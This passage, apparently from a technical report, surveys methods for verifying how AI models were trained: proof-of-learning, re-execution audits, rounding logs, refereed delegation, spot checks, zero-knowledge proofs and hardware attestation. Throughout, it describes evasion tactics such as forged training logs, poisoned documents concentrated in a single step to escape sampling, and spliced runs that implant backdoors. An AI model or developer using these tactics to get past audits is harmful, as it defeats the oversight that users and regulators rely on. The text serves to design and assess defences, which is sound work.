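Even a perfect list of checkpoints doesn't determine which data produced it. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) examines developers' claims to have removed someone's data from a model. A training step uses only the average gradient of a batch, and different batches can have the same average. In a model with one weight, a batch with gradients 1 and 5 produces the same update as a batch with gradients 2 and 4, because both average 3.

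Large batches make near-matches common. If the gradients of single examples have total variance σ², the chance that the average of b random examples lies more than ε from the overall mean is at most

σ² / (bε²)

so two large batches from the same source usually produce similar updates. Thudi and colleagues prove that, whatever positive tolerance the verifier sets, there are finite datasets with no example in common that can account for the same checkpoints. They also tested this on a small network that reads handwritten digits. For steps that had used a particular image, they found batches of 1,000 without it that led to within about 10⁻⁶ of the same weights, before hardware noise.

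They therefore argue that a claim such as "this model never learned from your data" must be about the procedure and backed by evidence that the developer followed it.

In practice, a tight tolerance still excludes many substitutes. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) reports that replacing an entire batch with other data usually gave errors several orders of magnitude above those of an honest repetition. When only one example in 2,000 differed, the results were inconsistent, and some errors were close to those of an honest repetition. Committing to the data before the run also helps, because the developer must then choose any substitute examples without knowing the weights they would have to match.

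### When a property survives the tolerance

Passing the check supports the claim that some accepted path leads near these weights. It is a much stronger claim that this recipe produced exactly these weights, or that an exact run of the recipe would end nearby. The verifier starts each repetition from a logged checkpoint, so it doesn't measure how the gaps between its results and the logged ones accumulate. If the tolerance is a hundredth of the distance between independent models, a hundred accepted gaps of that size in the same direction add up to the full distance, even if training doesn't amplify them.

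Suppose, however, that the released weights w are within a distance g of some weights v that the theorem does cover. Let f be the quantity the theorem limits, such as the score on an input, and let S be its sensitivity, meaning that f changes by at most S times the distance between two sets of weights. The property carries over from v to w if

S × g < margin

where the margin is how far f(v) is from the limit. When v is the verifier's own recomputed result, g is at most τ, so the sensitivity times the tolerance has to be below the margin.

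The logistic regression from earlier meets this condition easily. With the same curvature (m = 0.1) and learning rate (η = 0.1) as before, 100 exact steps shrink any earlier gap to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, of its size. If every segment of 100 steps passes with tolerance τ, the distance to an exact run is at most

τ (1 + 0.37 + 0.37² + …) ≈ 1.6 τ

apart from the verifier's own rounding. With inputs of length at most 1, S is 1. A tolerance of 0.001 can then change a score by at most 0.0016, and a theorem that guarantees a margin of 0.01 still holds. But this requires every segment to pass, and a spot-check covers only some of them.

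For deep networks, the sensitivity bound that can be proved is usually far too large to be useful. If each of 24 layers can double a change that reaches it, an error in the first layer's output can grow by a factor of 2²³, about 8 million. A margin of 0.01 would then need a tolerance near 10⁻⁹, finer than the spacing between 32-bit floating-point numbers near 1. Real networks may be much less sensitive, but the verifier would have to prove this for the property in question. No margin is known for the absence of a backdoor, and Choi and colleagues note that small changes to the weights could insert one.

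### Why nobody can yet prove a tolerance sound

Researchers have since forged logs that pass tolerance checks, some with a small fraction of the computation needed for training. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), several of whom also wrote the original proof-of-learning paper, examine what a proof of security would need.

For a single step, a sound check needs a tolerance large enough to accept, say, 99% of honest repetitions and small enough to accept at most 1% of forged steps. Fang and colleagues prove that these lower and upper limits exist under mild conditions, but nobody knows how to calculate them. Honest noise depends on the current weights, the hyperparameters, the hardware and the software, so a tolerance that suits one step may be too loose for another. The upper limit also depends on how the forger works.

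Making the tolerance proportional to the length of the update helps. Let u be the logged update and u′ the recomputed one. If

‖u − u′‖ < min(‖u‖, ‖u′‖)

then the angle between them is below 60°, so they point in broadly the same direction. This rule stopped every forgery known at the time, but Fang and colleagues don't claim that it is optimal or that it would stop new ones.

Checking a subset of the logged steps is enough to verify the whole run only if any bad step outside the subset guarantees a bad step inside it. Finding such a subset is another open problem and would require a much better understanding of how training steps depend on each other.

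Their last problem is whether someone who has a model's final weights can construct a valid training history with less computation than training takes. For a convex loss, everyone who trains to convergence reaches the same minimum, but for neural networks the question is open. It matters more for ownership than for theorems, because a developer who wants to pass off a model as the product of a certain recipe already has the full log of the real run and may not care about saving computation.

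### Making forgery unprofitable, or defining it

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, accept that a verifier can't catch every forgery and instead try to make cheating unprofitable. The system assigns the random seeds, the verifier repeats randomly chosen stages, and a trainer who fails the check loses the payment. The assigned seeds largely replace the tolerance, although the paper still allows a very small one for rounding differences between machines.

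A simplified calculation shows why this can work with few checks. Suppose a trainer spends 100 on honest training and is paid 120, for a profit of 20. A trainer who skips 10% of the stages spends only 90. With five random checks, the chance of passing is about 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the expected payment is 71 and the trainer loses 19 on average. Skipping fewer stages lowers the risk of being caught but also saves less money.

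This reasoning suits a market where people train models for money. The incentives don't deter someone for whom a backdoor is worth far more than the payment, and a change to one stage would usually go unnoticed. Zhao and colleagues discuss additions to their scheme to deal with attackers who ignore the incentives. They also propose rewards meant to keep verifiers checking even when almost nobody cheats.

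A formal treatment at the USENIX Security conference, Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, instead defines which forgeries a check should stop. It models each honest step as

next checkpoint = current checkpoint + computed update + noise

with a fixed bound on the noise, and states what a forger can and can't do. Under these assumptions, the paper argues, an honest history contains enough information to reconstruct realistic training data, while a forged one doesn't. The verifier therefore creates artificial data that reproduce the logged path, trains new models on them and measures how accurate those models are. When several people claim the same model, the one whose log gives the most accurate models wins. This scheme resisted the known forgeries in the paper's experiments and doesn't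 require anyone to hand over private data.

The explicit assumptions are an advance because a critic can see which one to challenge. But they describe a thief who stole a model without training it, not a developer who trained it on slightly different data from those declared. In the developer's case, there may be no rival log to compare. The reconstructed data also only have to resemble the real data, so they can't establish that the developer used one exact dataset.

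A verifier can avoid setting a tolerance by comparing hashes. In *SEDULity* (2025), a proof-of-learning scheme for blockchains, each verifier recomputes randomly chosen stages and accepts a stage only if the hash of the resulting weights matches the one the trainer submitted. An honest trainer can pass this check only if the trainer's and verifier's machines produce the same weights, bit for bit.

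## Auditing a run by repeating it exactly

In a *re-execution audit*, an auditor repeats a bit-exact run and checks whether it produces the same hash. A match confirms the run. If the hashes differ, a client who can't train the model can't tell whether the trainer or the auditor made a mistake.

### Searching for the disputed step

Srivastava and colleagues settle such disputes with a *verification game*, adapted from a design by Teutsch and Reitwießner for blockchains. The trainer builds a model for the client, and if the client becomes suspicious, an auditor repeats the run. A judge, who may only have enough computing power to repeat a small part of the run, decides between the trainer and the auditor.

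The trainer and the auditor each hash their checkpoints and build a Merkle tree from the hashes. If the roots match, the audit is over. Otherwise they compare hashes down the tree to find the first checkpoint that differs. Suppose there are eight checkpoints and the runs first differ at the sixth. The hashes covering checkpoints 1–4 match, so the first difference is in 5–8. The hashes covering 5–6 differ, but the hashes of checkpoint 5 match, so the first difference is at checkpoint 6. The judge then loads checkpoint 5, runs the next step and checks whose hash the result matches.

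Each comparison halves the range, so 80,957 steps need at most 17 comparisons after the roots are compared (2¹⁷ is 131,072), which takes about a kilobyte of hashes. For Open-1B, the judge would then need a checkpoint of about 16 gigabytes, including the optimizer's averages, and roughly 15 minutes on one H100. The auditor still has to repeat the whole run.

A trainer who refuses to reveal a hash by the deadline fails the audit, and an auditor who raised a false alarm loses when the judge repeats the step. An honest trainer can also lose if a faulty GPU silently corrupted that step, because the judge can tell that the trainer's numbers were wrong but not why.

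### Recording how the trainer rounded

The game works only if honest parties get the same bits. Srivastava and colleagues wanted auditors to be able to use a different kind of GPU without requiring everyone to add numbers in the same order. Their method trains in 64-bit precision, although the client needs only 32, and rounds to 32 bits after every layer. Differences between GPUs begin in the last digits, so rounding should remove them.

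Rounding to a lower precision usually removes differences caused by the order of addition. For example, adding 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 in 32-bit arithmetic gives two different totals depending on the order, but both round to the same number in FP16, a 16-bit format with 11 significant bits. Rounding does not remove the difference for 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2, because their sum is very close to 23.3828125, the midpoint between the neighboring FP16 numbers 23.375 and 23.390625. A tiny change in the 32-bit total can therefore change which of the two it rounds to.

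(10.02 + 13.1628…) + 0.2 → 23.3828144 → 23.390625

(10.02 + 0.2) + 13.1628… → 23.3828125 → 23.375

The total 23.3828144 is just above the midpoint, so it rounds up. The other total is exactly on the midpoint and rounds down under the format's rule for ties. Rounding has made the difference between the two totals about 8,000 times larger.

The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded. Suppose the target format holds only whole numbers. The trainer gets 7.4999, rounds it to 7 and logs "down". The auditor gets 7.5001, which would round to 8, but follows the log and also rounds to 7.

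The auditor would introduce new errors by copying every logged rounding direction. If the trainer gets 7.0001 and the auditor gets 6.9999, both should end at 7, the trainer by rounding down and the auditor by rounding up. An auditor who copied "down" would get 6. So the trainer logs a direction only if the value is farther than a threshold from the number it rounds to, and otherwise logs "ignore". With a threshold of 0.25, the trainer logs "down" for 7.4999 and "ignore" for 7.0001.

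If two GPUs never disagree by more than d, and neighbouring numbers in the target format are s apart, the threshold has to satisfy

d ≤ threshold ≤ s/2 − d

This is possible only if d is at most a quarter of s, which Srivastava and colleagues assume for every operation. They then raise the threshold where they can, because long runs of "ignore" compress well. The threshold came to 0.305 of the spacing for a convolution and 0.499 for normalization, where results differ less between GPUs.

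They tested every pairing of three NVIDIA GPUs (the A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti) as trainer and auditor. With the log, the final weights were identical each time. With 64-bit training and rounding but no log, the runs still diverged.

| | ResNet-50, an image classifier | GPT-2, a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 23 million | 117 million |
| Training | From scratch, 100 passes through CIFAR-10 | Fine-tuning, one pass through 1.1 million tokens of Shakespeare |
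| Compressed log per step | 96 MB | 20 MB |
| Corrections by the auditor per step | About 25 | About 21 |
| Time without rounding or logging | 24 s | 8 s |
| Trainer's time | 28 s | 11 s |
| Auditor's time | 31 s | 13.5 s |

Storage is the main drawback. At 96 MB per step, the log for the whole ResNet-50 run would take about 7.5 terabytes. The auditor needed only about 25 of the 456 million entries for each step, but nobody can yet predict which 25. Saving GPT-2's weights at every step, as a strict form of proof-of-learning would require, takes about 140 times as much space as the log.

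They also had to rewrite dropout, because PyTorch's random numbers can differ between GPUs even with the same seed. Five kinds of GPU gave identical results for requests of up to 40,960 numbers, but at 40,961 one of the older GPUs gave a different result.

The log gives a dishonest trainer some influence over the result. Where a value is close to a midpoint, the auditor accepts rounding in either direction, so 20 such values allow about a million outcomes. Srivastava and colleagues reply that all of these come from the declared data and settings, so the trainer can choose among them but can't insert a backdoor of their own design. They also found that models trained on different GPUs were only 1.1 apart in weight distance, compared with 133 for models that saw the data in a different order. The distance between GPUs may not stay this small in longer runs, because Summers and Dinneen found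 that changing one starting weight by a single bit changed the final model about as much as a new seed. A high-probability theorem should therefore cover every rounding the auditor would accept.

Arun and colleagues also object that nothing guarantees GPUs will always agree closely enough for the method to work. *OVIG* reports that rounding logs need 4.75 times the verification overhead of its own method and about 1,149 times the storage, but its method repeats only a sample of the run and tolerates small differences.

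### Two trainers and a referee

Verde, the protocol by Arun and colleagues, doesn't need a rounding log because everyone uses RepOps. It is a form of *refereed delegation*, in which a client gives the same job to two or more trainers and accepts the result if they agree. If they disagree, a referee with little computing power, who can be the client, works out who is wrong.

Verde first looks for the step at which the trainers diverged. Each trainer keeps, say, 20 checkpoints from the run. The referee finds the first one that differs, and the trainers repeat only the stretch before it, this time saving 20 checkpoints within that stretch. Four rounds are enough for 80,957 steps, because 20⁴ is 160,000. In total, each trainer repeats

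1/20 + 1/400 + 1/8,000 + … = 1/19

of the run, or about 5%. Keeping 100 checkpoints at a time reduces this to 1%, but for a model with eight billion weights the storage grows from a few hundred gigabytes to a few terabytes.

One step of a large model may still be too much for the referee. Verde therefore divides the step into operators, such as a single matrix multiplication. The trainers hash a record of each one, containing the operation, its connections and the hashes of its inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first record that differs and looks at what differs in it:

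- *The operation or its connections.* The referee compares both records with the model that the client specified.
- *An input.* It came either from the last checkpoint or from an earlier operator, and the trainers have already agreed on both. The referee asks them to show where the input appears there, which only one of them can do.
- *An output.* The referee repeats this one operator on the agreed inputs.

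Only a disputed output requires significant computation. Arun and colleagues estimate that this computation takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

The client is guaranteed the correct result if at least one trainer is honest. If all of them cheat in different ways, the referee eliminates all but one and accepts that one's wrong answer. If they all submit the same wrong answer, there is no dispute, so the referee checks nothing. The client therefore needs trainers who are unlikely to collude or share a fault, as they might if they rented the same data centre. Srivastava and colleagues similarly assume that at least one auditor is honest.

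On an A100 GPU, RepOps added 67% to the time for training a one-billion-weight Llama model and 126% to the time for fine-tuning an eight-billion-weight one. It added 312% for DistilBERT, a much smaller model, because small operations leave more of the GPU idle when the order is fixed. With two trainers, the one-billion-weight job uses about 3.3 times as much GPU time as a single ordinary run. These tests used one GPU and 32-bit arithmetic, so the slowdown for Open-1B is a better guide to training on a modern cluster.

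The approach also works for running a finished model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, 2026) presents a protocol in which a client uses two competing servers to identify the correct output in a logarithmic number of rounds.

### What random spot checks miss

An auditor who can't repeat the whole run can repeat randomly chosen steps after the developer has published all the hashes. If one of Open-1B's 80,957 steps is false, 1,000 checks miss it with probability

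1 − 1,000 / 80,957 ≈ 98.8%

For several false steps, the earlier formula for sampled segments gives these figures:

| False steps | Chance that 1,000 checks miss them all | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.8% | 76,900 |
| 10 | 88% | 21,000 |
| 50 | 54% | 4,700 |
| 250 | 4.5% | 960 |

A developer who adds undeclared data can choose which row applies. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights and found that the number of poisoned documents an attack needs hardly depends on the size of the dataset. Suppose a backdoor takes 250 documents. A typical step of Open-1B uses about 3,500 documents, so the developer could put one poisoned document in each of 250 steps or all of them in one step. 1,000 checks would expose the attack 95.5%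 of the time if it were spread over 250 steps, but only 1.2% of the time if it were confined to one. Concentrated poison might work less well, but the developer can test that privately beforehand.

Besides adding documents, a false step can join parts of different runs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns of such "glue-ing" attacks, which present the parts as one run. In the extreme case, a developer could follow the recipe for 80,956 steps and then swap in another model. As a defence, the paper suggests checking every segment with tests that need little compute, such as the loss measurements by Choi and colleagues. These tests would probably catch a swapped model, but they can miss a few poisoned documents.

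*Training Witnesses* replays about 1% of the steps and also fingerprints the weights at every step, by projecting each weight matrix onto a fixed set of directions and hashing the result. The fingerprints link the end of each step to the start of the next, so a developer can't easily change the weights between steps. For models of up to two billion weights, the system added at most 19% to training time. It almost always detected undeclared data in the amounts that earlier research had found effective for poisoning. But the tests spread those data evenly over the run, and replaying 1% of the steps would have a 99% chance of missing an attack confined to one step.

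Checking isolated steps also requires the weights just before each one. Gensyn published Open-1B's weights only every 100 steps, so checking the sixtieth step after a checkpoint means repeating the previous 59 as well. Checking whole segments avoids this waste, but the chance of catching false steps then depends on how they are distributed. A check of ten random 100-step segments would miss all 250 false steps about 5% of the time if they were scattered, and about 96% of the time if they were consecutive.

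*OVIG* compensates for sparse checks by requiring a deposit that the trainer loses if caught cheating. In its example, a five-member committee that checks 5% of a fine-tuning run adds 14.3% to the total computation, and the trainer has to deposit $493. Checking only 1% reduces the overhead to 3.1% but raises the deposit to $2,436. These deposits are large enough only if the trainer gains little by cheating. With a 5% chance of detection and *OVIG*'s allowance of 0.5% for false alarms, the deposit has to be about 21 times the value of a successful backdoor.

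Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to cover the whole of Open-1B together. Separate checks add up to a full audit if the starting weights come from the seed and each step's starting hash matches the previous step's final hash. But if volunteers pick steps at random, covering every step takes about 960,000 checks on average, so assigning them would be much better. The developer could also pose as a volunteer and approve false steps. One honest check of each step is enough to expose a false approval, because anyone can repeat a step on which two reports conflict.

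### What a full audit establishes

A complete audit shows that the weights are the output of the declared recipe: w = F(D, r). It rules out undeclared data, skipped steps and weights from another run.

The audit doesn't show that the recipe satisfies the theorem's assumptions. The hashes would still match if the developer had searched for a convenient seed, trained 20 models and released one of them, or drawn the data from a different source than the theorem requires. They would also match if the trainer and auditor used software with the same bug. For example, both could get the same wrong answer from the NVIDIA library that left out the last eight terms of some sums.

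The declared data may also contain the poison. Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that an audit doesn't remove a model's biases, although it does identify which data to search for them. For Open-1B, the search would cover 332 million documents. Reading them at one per minute would take more than 600 years, so people have to rely on automatic filters and justify trusting those too.

*Refereed Learning* (2025) studies how to check claims about a model's performance without knowing how it was trained. Such a check is often enough for a client who only wants an accurate model, but it can't replace an audit when the guarantee is about the training procedure, as with differential privacy.

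### Who can repeat a large run, and who may see it

A full audit takes about as much computation as the training itself, and for the largest models, few organisations besides the developer's competitors have enough hardware. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that a client could have two competing providers audit each other. Competitors would have a good reason to look for mistakes, but a developer with secret data or methods is unlikely to give them to a rival.

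Exact replay requires the data, the code and the intermediate weights. Srivastava and colleagues say their scheme works for closed models only with auditors whom the trainer trusts with the weights. *OVIG* doesn't keep data private during an audit, and *Training Witnesses* can certify less when the developer withholds the data. If only the final weights are public, outsiders can check that the developer didn't train on a particular test set, but they can't confirm what the training data were.

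*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that the operator give the full record of a run to a data centre that both sides trust, which would repeat parts of the run. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a version for commercial clients, who repeat selected blocks of a proprietary run inside a protected area of a processor. This version allows small numerical differences, so it gives up the certainty of an exact bitwise match in the recomputed results.

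Repeating a declared run can't reveal other runs the developer never mentioned. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose tapping every cable that carries information into or out of a data centre and hashing all the traffic. An auditor could later choose a hash and demand that the operator send the data behind it to a secure facility for inspection. This is meant to make it infeasible to smuggle out the results of undisclosed work. The proposal is still a design, and Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. If it works, it could help an auditor count the training attempts behind a released model, provided they all ran in data centres with taps.

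## Proofs and attestations that avoid repeating the run

A developer with secret data may refuse to let an auditor repeat the run, and a user without a cluster can't repeat it. Cryptography and special hardware can provide evidence in these cases. A *proof of training* is a cryptographic proof that given weights came from a committed procedure, and others can check it without repeating the run. An *attestation* is a hardware-signed statement of which code ran, on which inputs, and what output it produced.

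### Turning a training step into equations

To build a proof of training, the developer first commits to the dataset and the starting weights. The developer then writes each training step as equations over a finite field, here the whole numbers that wrap round to zero at a large prime. The proof shows that the developer knows a batch, weights and intermediate results that satisfy every equation and match the commitments. If the proof is *zero-knowledge*, it reveals nothing else about those values.

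Checking every equation would take as long as training, so the verifier uses random tests. The usual test for matrix multiplications is *sumcheck*. Suppose the prover (here the developer) claims that f(x, y) = 1 + 2x + 3y + 4xy sums to 18 over the four points where x and y are each 0 or 1.

1. The prover adds up the two values of y and sends g(x) = 5 + 8x. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 5 + 13 = 18, then picks a random x, say 7, and computes g(7) = 61.
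2. The prover sends h(y) = f(7, y) = 15 + 31y. The verifier checks that h(0) + h(1) = 15 + 46 = 61, then picks a random y, say 5, and computes h(5) = 170.
3. The verifier checks a single value of the original formula: f(7, 5) = 1 + 14 + 15 + 140 = 170.

A prover who claimed 19 would have to send a false g. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so at a random x the false g almost certainly gives a wrong value, which the prover then has to support with a false h. The last check fails unless one of the random numbers falls on a meeting point, which is very unlikely because p typically has about 77 digits. A sum of a million terms takes only 20 rounds. In training, f depends on the committed numbers, so for the last check the prover reveals one value and proves that it matches the commitments.

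The prover can also replace the verifier's random numbers with hashes of everything sent so far. The proof is then a file that anyone can check later.

Exponentials and similar functions are hard to write as sums and products. For these, the developer publishes a table of all allowed inputs with their outputs and proves that every input-output pair used in the run is in the table. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses tables with 65,536 entries. It splits each input to the exponential in attention into five digits, each with its own table.

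A proof of one step shows that the committed weights before it, together with the committed batch, lead to the committed weights after it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) links the steps with a chain of hashes:

h_{t+1} = H(h_t ‖ H(update) ‖ learning rate ‖ batch and step details)

The prover then merges the step proofs in pairs, replacing each pair with a single proof that both are valid. Eight step proofs become four, then two, then one, and the last proof covers the whole chain from the starting weights to the final weights.

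Such a proof establishes what a full re-execution audit does, w = F(D, r), without revealing the data. It covers every step, so a developer can't hide one undeclared batch among thousands of declared ones, as they can with spot checks. But its equations must correctly encode the claim. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, tested a reworked version of a program that proves the outputs of trained models. Its equations didn't tie the values of the weights to the claim, so proofs still passed after the weights changed.

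### What provers can handle today

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *zkDL*, designed a proof of training for networks with millions of weights and knew of no earlier one that could handle that size. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) added a way to merge the proofs of individual training steps. Its system, Kaizen, produces a 1.36-megabyte proof however long the run is. Proving one step took 22 minutes in the preprint, and *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites about 15 minutes from the published version.

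Liao and colleagues moved to language models with a system now called VeriLoRA. It covers low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The proof therefore doesn't show how the original weights were trained.

| System | One step of | Weights in the model | Time to prove the step | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | Full training, 16 examples | 10 million | 15–22 minutes | 0.1 s |
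| VeriLoRA | LoRA, one example | 3–13 billion, nearly all frozen | 2–4 minutes, plus 3–9 minutes for commitments | 2–4 s |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | LoRA | Not reported | 17–31 s | Under 0.2 s |

At 15 minutes per step, proving as many steps as Open-1B took would need more than two years, even for a network 160 times smaller than Open-1B. Xia and colleagues timed VeriLoRA's public code on a seven-billion-weight model and found that proving a step took 5,000 to 11,000 times as long as running it. One of them had also worked on VeriLoRA, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate how slow it was. If the lower factor applied to Open-1B's 27.8-day run, a proof would take about 380 years on the same machines.

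Much of the computation needed for a proof is arithmetic on very large numbers, often 256 bits wide, which GPUs have to split into many small operations. The prover also has to account for every intermediate value. VeriLoRA allocated about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total for one LoRA step of a seven-billion-weight model. It fits on one GPU only because it handles the layers one at a time.

Proofs of training are feasible for smaller models. This matters for differential privacy, which a user can't check by examining the finished model. Xia and colleagues review VeriDP, a 2026 system that proves each training step limited the influence of every example and added the declared noise. It handles models with up to 11.2 million weights and takes 0.34 to 8.5 seconds per example on one processor core. At that rate, one pass through 50,000 examples would take about five hours to five days.

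### Proving the result instead of the run

Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025), in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, object that a correct proof of a run can still certify a biased model, because the prover may have picked the seed. For convex problems they prove instead that the model is close to the mathematically best one. If the loss has curvature of at least m, as in the logistic regression described earlier, a single gradient gives a bound of this kind:

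distance from w to the best weights ≤ (length of the gradient at w) / m

With m = 0.1 and a gradient of length 0.0001, the weights are within 0.001 of the best ones. The seed, the number of steps and the order of additions no longer matter. This approach needs a convex loss, so it doesn't extend to neural networks.

Liang and colleagues also avoid proving the run, although they present their system as a proof of training. The developer commits to a model, the auditor then chooses some texts, and the developer proves the committed weights' loss on them. For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, the proof takes 41 to 59 seconds, a figure they got by adding up timings of the separate operations. Committing to the weights takes another two to three and a half minutes.

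This proof supports a file-level claim about secret weights. The auditor picks the texts after the commitment, so the texts can be the independent test examples that a bound such as Hoeffding's inequality needs. But the proof wouldn't help with a theorem about the training procedure, since a model from any source can have a low loss.

### The fixed-point gap

Finite-field arithmetic doesn't round, so these systems replace floating-point numbers with *fixed-point* ones, which are whole-number multiples of a small unit, and write any rounding as extra equations. The proof therefore covers the function F_fixed(D, r). A GPU that trains in bfloat16 computes a different function, F_bf16(D, r), so the two weight files have different hashes.

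Over a whole training run, rounding differences can change a model about as much as a new random seed does. If a developer trains in bfloat16 but proves a fixed-point copy of the run, the proof therefore covers a model that may be quite different from the released one.

The developer could start each step proof from the GPU's own checkpoint and accept a small distance between the results. But that brings back proof-of-learning's unsolved problem of choosing a tolerance.

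One solution is to train in fixed point and deploy exactly that model, so that the proof covers the file people use. Because integer sums are exact, the result also doesn't depend on the parallelism layout or the kind of chip. The theorem must be about fixed-point training too, but the rounding rules for fixed point are at least simple and explicit.

Rounding can reduce the trained model's quality. With a unit of 2⁻¹⁶, an ordinary rounding rule turns any update smaller than about 0.0000076 into zero, so a weight that needs many tiny updates never changes. Finer units or stochastic rounding would help but make the proof larger. Xia and colleagues cite evidence that small language models, once trained, give nearly the same output with 12-bit integers, but they leave open whether such formats also keep training accurate. Open-1B used 8-bit integers for only part of its arithmetic and still ended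 with a clearly worse loss than its bfloat16 counterpart.

### Proving the floating-point run itself

The other solution is to write the GPU's rounding into the equations. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposed a way to do this for the largest models. The developer would still train in bfloat16, with deterministic kernels, and prove only the parts of the run that an auditor selects. The protocol has five parts:

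1. *A committed specification.* Before training, the developer publishes one hash that covers the dataset, the starting weights and a private description of a training step. The description lists every operation, the number formats, the order of additions and the seeds.
2. *A proof of the first step.* The auditor picks random examples from the committed dataset. The developer trains on them for one step and proves that the result follows the specification, which ties the description to code that really runs.
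3. *Hashes during the run.* At every step, the GPUs hash six arrays in each layer: its input and output, the queries, keys and values of its attention, and the attention's output. The developer links these hashes into a chain.
4. *Network observations.* A device that the auditor installs on the cables between machines hashes the traffic. Without it, a developer could publish consistent hashes for a computation that never took place. A network card that signs its own reports could do the same job, with weaker security.
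5. *Sampled challenges.* The auditor commits to a secret seed before training and reveals it only once the chain of hashes is final. The seed selects steps, layers and individual numbers. The developer reruns the selected steps and proves that the numbers match the hashes, the recorded traffic and the specified arithmetic.

To answer a challenge, the developer also needs the weights from that step. For a model with 405 billion weights, each copy takes 810 gigabytes. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest keeping the latest 100 copies, which take 81 terabytes, and recomputing older ones from checkpoints.

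The native bfloat16 check works because a floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent and some digits, all of which are whole numbers. Equations over a finite field can therefore describe how to multiply two such numbers, add the product to a total and round. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this takes about 90 equations, which they call constraints, with a plausible range of 50 to 150. For functions with a single bfloat16 input, a table covering all 65,536 possible inputs is enough.

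Proving everything this way would be far too slow. One matrix multiplication in the 405-billion-weight model, for 2,048 tokens, needs

2,048 × 16,384 × 16,384 × 90 ≈ 5 × 10¹³ equations

At the speed they assume, a million equations per second on each GPU, 1,024 GPUs would need about 14 hours.

Ordinary shortcuts for checking a computation fail because of rounding. In exact arithmetic, a verifier can check that C = AB by picking a random vector r and comparing A(Br) with Cr, which takes much less work than multiplying the matrices. With rounding, the two can differ even when C is correctly rounded, so the test would reject an honest developer. For example, with three significant digits, 1.23 × 4.56 rounds to 5.61, and 5.61 × 7 gives 39.3, but 1.23 × (4.56 × 7) gives 39.2.

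The proposal therefore samples 4,605 of the multiplication's 33.6 million outputs, which takes about seven seconds. If a share f of the outputs is wrong, the sample misses all of them with probability

(1 − f)^4,605

This is about 10⁻²⁰ for f = 1%, and 1% for f = 0.1%. A single wrong output escapes 99.99% of the time.

### How much the low cost estimate buys

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cost the protocol for a $100 million training run of the 405-billion-weight model:

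| Item | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic training | 1.6–8.2% more time | Measured, but on a seven-billion-weight model and eight GPUs |
| Hashing during the run | 0.5–1.5% more time | Estimate for an improved program; a first version added 1.6–3.3% |
| Answering challenges | $326,000, or 0.33% of the budget | Estimate, based on an assumed proving speed |
| Total | About 2–10% | Estimate |
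| Time to a deployable proof of concept | About 36 months, so mid-2029 | Estimate |

Baker and colleagues' 2025 paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives a very different figure. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that the paper estimates zero-knowledge proofs would make training about 500,000 times as expensive, and they accept this as a fair description of existing methods. At that rate, a $100 million run would cost $50 trillion.

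Most of the difference comes from proving much less. Their example budget pays for 10,610 challenges over 100,000 steps, and most of these check only one operation. Even if every challenge checked a different step, a single false step would go unchecked at least 89% of the time. Proving every step at their price of about $14,000 per step would cost $1.4 billion, 14 times as much as the training, and would still check only a sample of the numbers within each step.

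That figure is also for 2,048 tokens, but a typical training step of Open-1B used 4.7 million. A weight's gradient adds up contributions from every token, so by the same formula the figure for proving a step of that size would be more than 60 times as large.

Sampling works well for verifying limits on computing power, the proposal's first target. If a developer secretly trains on α times the declared data, Q random checks of the inputs catch it with probability 1 − α^(−Q). Seven checks catch a doubling with 99% probability, and 49 catch an extra 10% with the same probability. But sampling would probably miss 250 poisoned documents in one step, as would a re-execution audit that samples steps. This many checks therefore gives little support to a theorem that needs every step to follow the recipe.

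Nobody has yet proved the backward pass of a full language model in native floating point. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this the riskiest part of their plan, and set a first target of just one million weights. Their circuit for multiplying and adding assumes rounding to the nearest value, but NVIDIA's tensor cores round differently. Each kind of chip would therefore need its own circuit, as the authors acknowledge, or honest runs would fail verification.

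Silent hardware errors would also make honest developers fail some checks. The proposal estimates that a run of this size would have between 100 and 1,000 such errors, and it has no method yet for telling them apart from cheating.

The protocol covers only the pretraining of dense models, which use all their weights for every token. It doesn't cover mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V4, because their routing depends on the data and the developer would have to commit to it at every step. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, runs spread over several data centres, or traffic between GPUs inside one machine. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think all of these cases call for extending the protocol rather than redesigning it.

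### What attestation measures and signs

Attestation avoids the arithmetic problem because the hardware records what went into the run and what came out, instead of checking the calculation. This hardware is often a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found in most servers.

A TPM has registers that software can't simply overwrite. Software can only add to them:

new value = H(old value ‖ hash of the next component)

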